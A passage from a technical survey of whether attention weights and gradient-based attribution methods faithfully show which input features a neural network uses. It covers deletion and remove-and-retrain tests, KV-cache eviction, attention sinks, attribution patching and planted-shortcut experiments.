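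In the earlier example, with weights of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 and contributions of 0.1, 0 and 20, attention and gradients rank the words differently. Deleting the words in order of attention raises the total from 0.19 to 3.7 and then to 19.7, so the "positive" decision flips only once all three words are gone. Deleting them in order of gradient removes the third word first, which flips the decision immediately.

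Trained models often behaved similarly. In 10 of the 16 models with encoders, removing features in gradient order flipped the decision with fewer removals than attention order for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, gradient order needed fewer removals than attention order at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. Attention order often did better than random order, and the product order was often slightly more efficient than gradient order.

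In 14 of the 24 models, deleting the hidden state ranked highest by the gradient order flipped fewer decisions than deleting the one ranked highest by attention. The gradient order's advantage must therefore come mostly from texts that need several deletions. Deleting the product order's top-ranked state flipped more decisions than deleting attention's in every model.

When deleting hidden states in gradient order flips the decision with fewer deletions than attention order does, this is fairly direct evidence about states with lower attention ranks. Suppose deleting the five states ranked highest by gradient flips the decision, but deleting the five with the most attention does not. At least one of the five chosen by gradient must then be outside the top five by attention, though its attention weight need not be tiny. Serrano and Smith also added up the original attention on the deleted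 states. For most models, this total was typically lower by about 0.25 or more for the gradient and product orders than for the attention order, so the rankings disagree about more than the many words with almost no attention.

### Why the flips came so late

Under every ranking, flipping the decision took a surprising number of deletions. The flat models often attend to hundreds of words, and softmax gives most of them minuscule weights, yet flipping the decision often required removing many of these low-weight words as well as the few heavy ones. For some models and rankings, the median text kept its class until nearly every hidden state was gone. Serrano and Smith conclude that in many cases the high-weighted states were not the reason for the decision.

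A decision that flips only after many states have been deleted is good evidence of redundancy, but weaker evidence that the model was using the low-attention words all along. Deleting states scales up the remaining attention weights. If the deleted states had 95% of the attention, the other weights grow twentyfold, and a word with a weight of 0.001 now has 0.02. When the decision survives, the remaining states evidently contain enough information to support it, but they may have contributed very little before the deletion.

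Much of the redundancy comes from the encoder. Flat models with a convolutional encoder flipped much sooner than those with a recurrent one, and models without an encoder flipped sooner still. A recurrent encoder apparently copies the signal from a few informative words into many hidden states, so deleting some copies has little effect. For the same reason, the test can't show which words the model ignored.

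In models without an encoder, each hidden state comes from a single word, and attention ranked the words about as well as the gradient or better. Ranking by the product of the two was still often more efficient. These models were less accurate, by about 3 to 6 percentage points for the flat ones, and even random deletions flipped their decisions sooner. Their decisions were evidently more brittle, which may account for part of the improvement in attention's ranking.

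Serrano and Smith studied only text classification and only the final attention layer. Their ranking tests count only decision flips, so they miss effects too small to change the decision.

### Inputs the model has never seen

The main objection to deletion tests is that the model may react to the damage rather than to the loss of information. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Their ResNet-50 image classifier reached 76.68% accuracy on ImageNet. When they replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on images with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%, so the damaged images still contained most of the information needed to classify them, even though the original network couldn't use it.

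Deleting features can distort the evidence in either direction. Deleting a feature that the model ignores may still change the output, because the model wasn't trained on inputs with such gaps. A bad ranking of features by importance can also look good, because every deletion lowers accuracy. Hooker and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial data that had 4 informative features out of 16, which they deliberately ranked last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed features from the top of the ranking. With retraining, it stayed the same until all 12 uninformative features were gone.

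The ROAR benchmark, short for "remove and retrain", deletes the pixels that an attribution method scores highest from every training and test image, trains new networks on the altered images and measures how far accuracy falls. Deleting the pixels chosen by a good method should reduce accuracy more than deleting random ones. On three image datasets, the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients all did worse than random at every level of deletion. The gap was widest when 90% of the pixels were deleted.

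Removing the top 90% of pixels leaves only the palest tenth, those with the lowest scores. Networks trained on that tenth were more accurate than networks trained on a random tenth, so the pixels that these methods rated least important held more usable information about the class than randomly chosen pixels did.

Part of the reason may be how the methods ranked pixels. If scores keep their signs, a pixel with a strongly negative score ranks below pixels that have no effect. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores first, the three methods did slightly better than random. Two methods that combine scores from many noisy copies of the image, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better.

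### What retraining can and can't settle

Because ROAR retrains the network, it can show that low-scoring pixels contain information about the class even if the original network never used it. Hooker and colleagues argue, however, that a fall in accuracy makes it very likely that the deleted features were informative to the original model. If accuracy doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, since the features may have been useless or redundant.

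The benchmark also gives better scores to deletions of certain shapes. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two kinds of random deletion on photographs of birds. A retrained network reached 71% accuracy when half of the pixels were deleted at scattered positions, but only 28% when one random rectangle of the same total area was deleted. Neither mask contains any information about the model. The rectangle does more harm because it can hide the whole bird, whereas scattered missing pixels are easy to guess from their neighbours.

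Blurring a heatmap makes its bright regions more compact but can't add information about the model, because it uses only the heatmap. Song and colleagues still found that blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. Compactness may therefore have helped SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which Hooker and colleagues describe as removing whole objects while the other methods remove scattered pixels. Compactness is less clearly the reason plain gradients did worse than randomly chosen pixels, because random pixels are scattered too.

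Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted the benchmark to text and fixed its problem with redundancy. A model may classify the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." by relying on "great", and a faithful method would then give "liked" a low score. But after "great" is masked, a retrained model can switch to "liked", so accuracy stays high and the faithful method appears to have failed. They therefore recompute the scores after each round of masking and retraining. "Liked" then gets the highest score and is masked in the next round.

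Each result is summarized as a percentage. At 0%, masking by score does no more harm than masking at random. At 100%, the first round of masking would reduce performance to the level of a fully masked text. The BiLSTM models are the kind that Jain and Wallace studied, and RoBERTa is a transformer.

| Dataset | Attention, BiLSTM | Gradient, BiLSTM | Gradient, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 29.8 | 3.1 | 25.4 |
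| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 26.1 |
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | 50.7 |
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 57.9 |
| Anemia | 7.6 | 1.0 | 18.2 |

Attention was among the most faithful methods on every dataset except SST. This is evidence against the more pessimistic readings of Jain and Wallace. No method was best everywhere. On IMDB, the gradient was close to useless for the BiLSTM but clearly informative for RoBERTa.

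Performance usually fell most steeply when the top-ranked 10% or 20% of tokens were removed. Madsen and colleagues infer that the scores identify the most important tokens fairly well but become noisy further down the ranking. A method can therefore deserve to pass this test even if its low scores are almost uninformative.

They also point out that masking can leak the answer. If "bad" is a strong sign of a negative review, the procedure masks it in negative reviews and leaves it in positive ones. The retrained model can then learn that any review still containing "bad" is positive. This leak makes an explanation method look less faithful than it is. Because every round trains a new model, the test also evaluates an architecture rather than the particular model somebody wants to explain.

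### Models that expect gaps

Another answer to the objection is to train the model on masked inputs first. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues for testing explanations only on altered inputs that the model has learned to handle. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, turned this into a general method for RoBERTa. During fine-tuning, they left half of each batch of texts intact and masked a random share of the tokens in the other half, from none to all.

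The extra training did not reduce accuracy on average across 16 datasets. In a statistical test of the models' internal vectors, masked texts were consistently classed as normal for these models, with a few exceptions at 100% masking, but not for models with ordinary fine-tuning. The experimenter can now mask tokens and measure the effect on the same model that makes the predictions, without retraining it.

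Most attribution methods beat random masking under these conditions, and the best were those that mask tokens and measure the effect. On the film reviews of SST-2, the gradient scored about 40 on the percentage scale above, integrated gradients with signs scored 106, and leaving out one token at a time scored 171. Scores above 100 are possible because signed methods can push the model towards the wrong class, which is worse than having no text. Masking methods would be expected to do well on a test that masks tokens, but for the same reason, masking a word is a better way to find out what happens without it than looking at its gradient.

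The recipe has to be applied during training, so it can't test a model already trained in the ordinary way.

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, tried a softer kind of deletion. They randomly set some of the numbers in each token's vector to zero, more of them for tokens with higher scores, so that no token had to be removed completely. To compare tests, they counted how often a real attribution method's scores did better than random scores on each one. The real scores did better 39% of the time with ordinary deletion of the top tokens and 53% of the time with soft deletion, which is an improvement but still not very good. The comparison also assumes that real scores are more faithful than random ones, which is partly what such tests are supposed to find out.

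### Comparing with random deletions

A random baseline can avoid the problem without any training. The experimenter deletes the tokens chosen by the explanation from one copy of the text and the same number of random tokens from another. The damage to both copies is similar, so any difference in the model's decisions should come from the choice of tokens.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, applied this idea to seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Their test is especially relevant here because it removes the low-scoring tokens. It keeps the top fifth of the text, deletes or replaces the other four fifths and calculates how much of the prediction is left:

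retained share = (s_kept − s_empty) / (s_full − s_empty)

In one example, a model's confidence in its original answer is 0.78 when given the full text of a film review, 0.50 when given an empty text, and 0.72 when given only the words "gorgeous" and "seductive". The two words therefore retain 0.22/0.28, or 79%, of the confidence the full review adds over the empty text. The test then repeats the calculation with 50 random sets of the same size. If the explanation beats 46 of them, its win rate is 92%.

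A high win rate shows only that the chosen words preserve more than a random handful would. The model may still have used the discarded words, and in this example they account for about a fifth of the gain in confidence.

Across four English tasks, the win rate under deletion was below 50% in 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and method. Fourteen of these used gradients, which often gave the highest scores to function words such as "a" at the start of a sentence. Basu and Chakraborty call all 18 "anti-faithful", which is too harsh because only two were below 40% and several were within two percentage points of 50%. But when a method does no better than picking words at random, its low scores don't show that the model ignores those words.

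Even with the random baseline, the results still depended on how the experimenter removed tokens. Basu and Chakraborty also tried replacing the low-scoring tokens with stretches of other texts from the same dataset. For a Llama 3.2 model judging whether one sentence implies another, attention's win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. For the same model on long IMDB reviews, the win rate was higher with replacement (91.8%) than with deletion (71.3%). Qwen's results on the sentence task were nearly the same with both methods (77.3% and 77.5%).

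They sensibly recommend trusting a verdict more when both ways of removing text agree. A claim that the model ignored a word should hold under both methods.

### High weights that count against the answer

Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show whether a feature supports the model's answer or counts against it. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) examined how often this misleads by removing the feature with the largest score and checking whether the model's confidence moved in the direction the score implied. If confidence rose after they removed a feature with a large positive score, the feature had been lowering confidence in the answer, and they counted a violation. They averaged the results over three ways of removing features to reduce the influence of the unusual inputs that any one method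 creates.

| Score | Yelp | AG News | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Attention × size of gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

In more than a quarter of the cases, the feature with the most attention was evidence against the answer it seemed to explain. Multiplying attention by the gradient nearly eliminated this mismatch, but using only the gradient's sign or only its size was not enough. Liu and colleagues found that the mismatch generally became more common as they added layers to the models.

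These errors concern bright features, and the model certainly uses a feature that suppresses the answer. They affect pale features only when the heatmap omits negative scores or sorts them to the bottom. For example, suppose a review praises "good service" and complains of "horrible garbage". A heatmap that shows only the positive evidence for a negative verdict would leave the praise blank, although the model might have been more confident in that verdict without the praise.

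### One attention layer, two outcomes

*When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?*, the fake-speech study mentioned earlier, scores 13 layers of a large speech encoder rather than parts of the recording. The attention weights show how strongly a set of hand-designed acoustic measurements draws on each layer. The experimenter removed one layer at a time from the attention computation and recorded how much the error rate rose.

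For replayed recordings, removing layers with more attention tended to hurt performance more (correlation 0.62, p = 0.03). For synthetic speech, the correlation was −0.28 (p = 0.35), which is consistent with no relationship, given only 13 layers. The attention map looked equally trustworthy in both settings because it hardly changed when the experimenter recomputed it on resampled recordings.

A second experiment, which removed the whole attention branch, suggests why. The error rate rose from 2.00% to 2.76% for replayed recordings but fell from 2.19% to 1.52% for synthetic speech. The classifier also receives a plain average of all 13 layers, which bypasses attention, and this average was evidently enough for synthetic speech. A layer that gets almost no attention can therefore still influence the decision through the average. Modern networks have many such routes around attention, and an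 attention heatmap doesn't show them.

### Throwing away text that gets little attention

Language models offer a large practical test of whether tokens with low attention matter. While generating text, a model stores key and value vectors for every earlier token in a cache, so that later tokens can attend to it. The cache takes up a lot of memory, and several systems shrink it by discarding the vectors of the tokens that receive the least attention.

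H2O (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) keeps the most recent tokens and those that have accumulated the most attention so far. It reduced the cache to about a fifth of its size with little loss of quality on the tasks tested. SnapKV (2024) keeps the earlier positions that get the most attention from the last stretch of the prompt. It performed about as well as the full cache on a range of long-text tasks. These results are good evidence that a model can usually do without the cached vectors of most low-attention tokens.

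The losses appear when the model later needs text that it didn't need before. In *Quest* (2024), Tang, Zhao and colleagues hid a password in a long text and asked for it at the end. H2O nearly always failed, because it had discarded the password before the question arrived. SnapKV can take the question into account if it comes at the end of the prompt, but a second question may need different text. According to *KVzip* (2025), methods that select text for one question lose accuracy on others even when they keep 90% of the cache. Low attention in these cases reflects what the model is doing at the moment, so it doesn't establish that the text is irrelevant to the conversation.

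Kobayashi and colleagues had argued that attention heatmaps should account for the length of each token's value vector. Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024) applied the same idea to choosing which tokens to discard. They multiplied each token's attention by the length of its value vector and discarded the tokens with the lowest products. In two 7-billion-parameter models, this worked better on most of 16 long-text tasks than using attention alone. The improvement is consistent with how attention computes its output, which is a sum of value vectors weighted by attention. But the product still leaves out the vector's direction and what later questions may require.

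Many language models attend heavily to the first tokens of a text, whatever those tokens are. These tokens are called attention sinks. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), Xiao, Tian and colleagues gave a Llama 2 model a cache of only the 1,024 most recent tokens. Its perplexity rose to over 5,000, so it could barely predict text. Keeping the first four tokens as well brought perplexity down to 5.40. Replacing those four with line breaks gave 5.60, so their meaning hardly mattered.

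The usual explanation is that softmax forces a head to distribute all its attention even when no token has useful information for it, and a sink with a short value vector can absorb that attention with little effect on the head's output. Gu, Pang and colleagues found support for this in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. In their models of up to a billion parameters, sinks did not appear when the attention weights no longer had to sum to 1. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) add that sinks may help deep models by limiting how much information tokens exchange.

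An attention sink, such as BERT's separator token, can leave the words around it with low attention weights even when those words supply most of the weighted sum. Sinks also complicate deletion tests that rescale the remaining weights. Deleting a sink with 90% of the attention would multiply every other weight by ten, so the resulting change would reveal very little about the sink's content.

### Gradient estimates that miss important components

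Researchers face the same problem with gradients when they try to find which components of a language model, such as attention heads or single neurons, cause a given behaviour. The standard test, activation patching, runs the model on one prompt, replaces a component's value with its value from a different prompt, and measures the change in the output. But every component needs its own run, and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion neuron positions to test on a 1,024-token prompt.

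Attribution patching, or AtP, estimates all these effects at once from a gradient:

estimated effect = (value on other prompt − value on this prompt) × gradient of the output

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) use gradient-based estimates to choose which components to patch. Patching the components with the largest estimates exposes false positives. A component with a wrongly small estimate never gets patched, so false negatives are the more dangerous error. Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of false negatives.

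The first is saturated attention. When only one key changes, its attention weight is a sigmoid of the similarity score. At a score of 6, the weight is 0.9975 and the slope is 0.0025. If the other prompt would lower the score to 0, the gradient predicts that the weight will fall by 0.015, but it actually falls by 0.4975, more than thirty times as much. The improved method, AtP\*, recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. In Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter language model, this correction removed many false negatives and added less compute than two extra runs of the model.

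The other cause is cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, so its true effect is 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, it gives −0.99 for that part, and the estimated total is only 0.01. AtP\* reduces this error by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This requires a backward pass for every layer.

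Kramár and colleagues also give a way to bound the remaining false negatives. After directly testing the components with high estimates, they patch random subsets of the rest, many components at a time. In a simplified case, if one important component is among the rest, each random half has a ½ chance of including it, and ten random halves have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of all missing it. If none of the ten changes the output much, a large missed effect is unlikely. This reasoning is weaker if other components in the same subset can cancel the effect.

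Anyone who wants to dismiss the pale words in a heatmap could run the same check on random groups of them.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) argue that corrections like the one for saturated attention are incomplete, because most of the error comes from curvature in the network after the patched component. They measured the curvature of the whole network and found it 2 to 66 times as large as the component's own, with almost no correlation between them (0.04). Their remedy adds a second-order term and uses its size, relative to the gradient estimate, as a warning sign:

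reliability score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |gradient estimate|

Here δ is the change in the component and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. A score near 1 or above means that the omitted curvature term may be as large as the estimate. If the estimate is exactly zero, the score is treated as infinite and the component is flagged, which is the right default for avoiding false negatives.

For the saturated sigmoid, the second-order term is 0.044 and the gradient estimate is 0.015, so the score is about 3, which correctly signals that the gradient estimate is unreliable. Adding the two terms gives an estimated fall of only 0.059, far short of the actual 0.4975. Zhang and Wang therefore also divide large changes into smaller steps and correct each one separately. With five steps, the estimate for the sigmoid is 0.488. In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, five steps reduced the error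 by up to 82%.

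## Tests on models whose used features are known

When a deletion test and a heatmap disagree, researchers can't tell which is right, because they don't know which features the model used. Several groups have therefore altered the data or the network so that they know in advance that a model uses a certain feature, or that it can't. If only one feature in the data predicts the label, an accurate model must be using it, so a low score for that feature is a false negative. If a network has no connection from a feature to the output, the model can't use that feature, so a high score is a false positive. Randomization tests can't tell these errors apart, because they only check whether a heatmap depends on the model's weights.

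### Forcing a model to use a planted feature

*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2022) starts from a problem in medical imaging. Suppose a cancer centre prints a small timestamp in the corner of its X-rays and a general hospital doesn't. Most of the cancer cases come from the centre, so the timestamp predicts cancer, and a model may learn to use it. But the model may instead rely on the medical signs and ignore the timestamp, even if the timestamp predicts the label perfectly.

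Planting a feature in the training data does not guarantee that an accurate model uses it. An earlier test, which gave dogs and birds different backgrounds, relied on the assumption that an accurate model must be using the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same data and found that it was accurate on the animals alone as well as on the backgrounds alone, so a model could be accurate without using the background.

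Their own method first weakens the original features. In a two-class task, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. A model using only the original features then has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). With r = 0.8 this ceiling is 80%, and with r = 0.5 it is 50%, the same as guessing. They then plant a feature according to the new label, for example by adding a watermark to every image whose new label is positive. A model that exceeds the ceiling must be using the watermark. With r = 0.5 and 200 test images, the chance of guessing at least 95% correctly is about 10⁻⁴⁴, so luck is not a plausible explanation for accuracy that high.

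A model can also use the absence of a feature as evidence. If only positive images have a watermark in the corner, the model may answer "negative" because the corner is empty. The empty corner then counts as a used feature in negative images.

### Attention that misses the deciding words

For the text experiments, Zhou and colleagues gave random labels to 12,000 beer reviews. They changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in the reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. They then trained a BiLSTM with an attention layer much like the one Wiegreffe and Pinter used. It classified over 97% of the test reviews correctly, which it could only do by using the articles.

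Articles were the only words that mattered. They made up 7.9% of the words and got 8.6% of the attention, so anyone looking at a heatmap of these weights would have had almost no chance of identifying them. This clear false negative is stronger evidence than the adversary that Wiegreffe and Pinter built, because nobody trained this model to attend to the wrong words.

Two harder versions split each review in half. In one, the articles in the first half matched the label, and those in the second half were all "a" or all "the", chosen at random. The other swapped the roles of the halves. The researchers trained 11 models on each of the three datasets, and all were over 97% accurate. The table gives the average share of attention and its standard deviation across the runs, followed by the share of words.

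| Articles that match the label | Attention on matching articles | Their share of words | Attention on random articles | Their share of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.3% ± 2.4 | 7.9% | none present | none present |
| First half only | 15.9% ± 25.7 | 4.1% | 5.9% ± 4.0 | 3.8% |
| Second half only | 12.0% ± 8.4 | 3.8% | 12.6% ± 9.3 | 4.1% |

In the last row, articles that had nothing to do with the label got slightly more attention than the articles that determined it, so the attention scores produced a false positive as well as the false negative.

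In the first training run on the dataset in the middle row, attention fell almost exclusively on the matching articles. Ten more runs did not reproduce this pattern. The average and the standard deviation of 25.7 are about what one would get if the first run had put 93% of its attention on those articles and the other ten about 8% each. A researcher who had trained only one model could easily have published the opposite conclusion.

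The most likely cause is mixing in the encoder. Redundancy is less convincing because, although a model could rely on one "the" and ignore the rest, without mixing that one article would need enough weight to decide the outcome. Zhou and colleagues didn't repeat the test without an encoder, so their result applies to the words on the heatmap, not the hidden states.

They say their results settle the debate over attention "at least on the modified dataset". That seems right for heatmaps over words. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) showed more generally that models can assign almost no attention to features they demonstrably rely on.

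### Weights that carry the answer themselves

Besides mixing in the encoder, an accurate model's attention can be misleading because of what Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020) call a combinatorial shortcut in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*. The pattern of attention weights can itself contain information about the label, and the layers after the attention layer can learn to use it.

Suppose every review contains "the" and "of", and their hidden states contribute 1 and −1 to the output. The attention layer gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1 when the review is positive, and 0.1 and 0.9 when it is negative. The weighted sum is 0.8 in the first case and −0.8 in the second, so the classifier is always right. The heatmap highlights "the" or "of", though neither word describes the film. It does not highlight the words that determined the weights, perhaps "awful" or "superb".

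This produces both false positives and false negatives at the word level. The false negatives are more serious here, because the model couldn't have chosen the right weights without the sentiment words. Deleting the hidden state at "awful" from the sum while keeping the other weights in proportion would not reveal the error either, because the model has already used that state's information to set the weights on "the" and "of".

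In *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022) study inputs made of several segments, only one of which determines the label. A good heatmap should therefore highlight that segment. They describe several ways a model can be accurate while its attention fails to identify the segment, and show that ordinary training can produce such models.

A model can be accurate even when its attention weights don't show which segment it uses. Suppose the relevant one of four segments has a value of 4 or −4, depending on the class, and the other three have a value of 0. If the model gives each segment a weight of ¼, the sum is 1 or −1, and its sign always gives the right class, although the relevant segment has the same weight as the three useless ones. If the relevant segment's weight falls to 0.1 and the others rise to 0.3, the sum is 0.4 or −0.4. The model is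 still always right, but the only segment it uses now has the lowest weight. Training on accuracy alone does little to discourage either solution. Pandey and colleagues found that training methods which encourage sparse attention, with most of the weight on few segments, made the attention easier to interpret.

### Planted shortcuts and other scores

Scores other than attention also miss planted words. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in text classification data and checked whether attribution methods ranked them first. The simplest shortcut was a single token that determined the label. In the harder ones, a token affected the label only if another was present, or the label depended on the order of two tokens. They tested several gradient-based methods and LIME on BERT and an LSTM, a recurrent network.

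If an ordinary word takes the place of a shortcut token at the top of the ranking, the shortcut is a false negative and the ordinary word is a false positive. Some of the most popular configurations of these methods did poorly even with simple shortcuts. But for BERT, the length (L2 norm) of the gradient with respect to a token's vector did remarkably well, even though it is a very simple score, close to the plain gradient saliency that more elaborate methods are supposed to improve on. Results differed between the two kinds of model, so a method that works well on BERT may not work well on other models.

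### Planted artifacts in photographs

Tests on images also gave mixed results. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to distinguish pairs of similar bird species after assigning the labels at random. They added one of five artifacts to the positive images: a watermark, blurring, pixel noise, or a change of brightness or hue. For the 70 networks that reached an accuracy of over 95%, they calculated the share of the total score, ignoring signs, that fell in the region where the artifact was or would have been. A faithful map should place nearly 100% of the score there.

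The tests covered the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. None consistently put close to 100% of the score inside the region the network used. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% when the region covered 40% of the image. The average pixel inside the region then scored about 3.3 times as much as the average pixel outside it, so SHAP correctly scored the region higher, and the other 31% would mostly be false positives. When a region covering 40% of the image gets only about 40% of the score, the map is no better than a random one, and many of the pixels the network used must score lower than pixels it didn't need.

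The methods often detected the network's use of a watermark when it was present, but not when its absence caused a negative answer. Methods such as LIME alter parts of the image and measure how the output changes. They can cover an existing watermark, but covering parts of an empty corner never creates one. The corner therefore gets a low score, even though adding a watermark there could change the network's answer.

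The researchers also saved each network at several stages of training. As accuracy rose, the network must have relied more on the artifact, so the artifact's share of the score should have risen too. Only SHAP's scores for watermarks followed this pattern consistently. In another experiment, SHAP gave higher shares to more visible watermarks. People looking for hidden artifacts need the opposite, since they can spot a large watermark without help.

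With r above 0.5, the original image also predicts the label to some extent, and it is less obvious what the scores should be. Zhou and colleagues used Shapley values to set a minimum. For a perfectly accurate model, the planted feature alone raises accuracy from 0.5 to 1. Added to the original features, it raises accuracy from at most r to 1. The average of these two gains, divided by the total gain of 0.5, is at least

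½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − r)] / 0.5 = 1.5 − r

With r = 0.7, the artifact should therefore get at least 80% of the score. Many of the maps fell short of the minimum. For artifacts other than watermarks, even SHAP didn't show the expected decline as r rose, although it is meant to approximate Shapley values. (SHAP normally explains a model's output and this calculation concerns its accuracy, so a mismatch isn't necessarily an error in SHAP.)

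These experiments give stronger evidence for false negatives than for false positives. High accuracy proves that the network used the artifact, but not that it ignored the bird. Feathers unrelated to the label can still change the network's logits slightly while rarely altering its decision, and a heatmap that highlights them would then be partly right. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that other features may distract the model, but they put the effect at no more than the model's 5% error rate, which limits the effect on accuracy but not on the logits.

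### Regions with no connection to the output

A firmer test for false positives changes the network so that parts of the input cannot affect a given output. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) arranged four photographs in a 2 × 2 grid. They passed each photograph separately through the convolutional layers and gave each its own classification head, the final part of the network that produces the logits, so no photograph could affect the logits of the other three. The top-left and bottom-right photographs showed the same class, to catch methods that highlight anything resembling the class whether or not the network used it.

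The measure is the share of positive scores that falls on the connected photograph. A perfect map gets 1 and a uniform one gets 0.25. The plain gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients scored close to 1, because the gradient with respect to a disconnected photograph is exactly zero. Occlusion, which covers one patch at a time and records the change in the output, also did well.

Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs of the repeated class, a false positive, because it averages the gradient of each feature map (the grid of responses from one filter) over the whole image before multiplying it by the responses. Suppose a filter for fur produces a 2×2 feature map, with a response of 5 in the top-left and bottom-right corners and 0 in the other two. The gradient is 1 in the top-left corner and 0 in the other three. The average gradient is ¼, so the top-left and bottom-right corners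 both get a score of 1.25, although only the top-left can affect the output. Layer-CAM, a variant that skips the averaging, didn't have this problem.

RISE, which covers random parts of the image, also gave scores to disconnected photographs. An irrelevant pixel can receive part of the score due to a relevant one when both happen to be visible in the same trials.

In the extended version, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023), the pattern also held for larger networks such as VGG19 and ResNet-152. That version adds layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which did very well. But Rao and colleagues warn that rewriting the network without changing its outputs could make LRP give scores to the disconnected regions. LRP's good result therefore depends partly on how the network is written.

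The near-perfect results are reassuring about bright regions, but they don't make it safer to dismiss pale ones, because the test only checks that unused features score zero, as the dummy axiom requires. A map that put its entire score on one pixel of the connected photograph would get a perfect 1, even if the network used a thousand other pixels there. Rao and colleagues say that they can't judge scores within the connected photograph.

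### Gradients on an uninformative block

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, found an apparent false positive for the plain gradient. They made each image by stacking two blocks, a handwritten 0 or 1 that determined the class and a "null block" with the same square pattern in every image. The digit was at the top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest.

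The trained networks were 99.99% accurate, and setting the whole null block to zero left nearly every prediction unchanged. But the gradients highlighted the null block as well as the digit. When the researchers trained networks on images that always had the digit at the top, the gradients highlighted only the digit. They use the term "feature leakage" for the effect in which the gradient highlights places where the deciding feature appears in other images.

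They also prove that leakage can occur in a simplified version. In the smallest form of this version, each input has ten numbers. One of the first five, chosen at random, is 1 or −1 and gives the class, and the rest are 0. For very wide networks with one hidden layer, one of the solutions that training may approach has gradients of equal size for the first five numbers and zero gradients for the last five. Networks with 10,000 hidden units behaved the same way and classified every test input correctly.

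The network in the proof depends only on the sum of the first five numbers. For an input that starts 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, blanking the second number does nothing, since it is already 0, so the network ignores it in the removal sense. But changing it to −2 turns the sum from 1 to −1 and reverses the decision, so the network doesn't ignore it in the strict sense. The gradient correctly shows that the output responds to the second number.

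The same is probably true of the null block. Its contents carry no information about the class, but a digit could have appeared there, so the network has to detect whether one did. By the standard of Zhou and colleagues, a heatmap may highlight the block. Occlusion also highlighted it, which suggests that covering parts of it changed the output a little, though usually not enough to change the predicted class. Highlighting the null block is therefore a false positive if the heatmap is meant to show where the evidence in this image is, but not if it is meant to show what the output depends on.

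In the same experiments, layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted only the null block for some images and left the digit pale, which is a false negative by either standard.

Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered slightly to cause errors, largely removed the leakage. The gradients of these networks highlighted the digit and suppressed the null block. The other methods tested on them also avoided leakage, except LRP on ResNet-18. This is the clearest success in the study, but it requires changing the network, so it can't fix the heatmap of an existing one. The adversarially trained networks for real photographs were also less accurate on unaltered images.

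Shah and colleagues then trained new networks on real photographs, keeping only the pixels with the largest gradients or only those with the smallest. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the pixels with the smallest gradients gave better accuracy when less than about 40% of the pixels were kept. When the gradients came from adversarially trained networks, the pixels with the largest gradients gave better accuracy. Like other retraining tests, this one suggests, but does not prove, that the original models used features with low gradients.

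### Training a model to highlight the right region

If a network's heatmap highlights the wrong region, researchers can train the network until the heatmap highlights the right one. Two studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about what this training achieves.

Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, use masks that mark where the object is in each training image. They add a term to the training loss that rewards high scores inside the mask and penalizes high scores outside it:

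loss = classification loss + λ × (average score outside − average score inside)

The paper calls these scores "attention", but they come from Grad-CAM, not from an attention layer. On photographs of cats and dogs, the training raised the overlap between a vision transformer's heatmap and the mask from 7.9% to 79.9%, measured as their shared area divided by the total area they cover.

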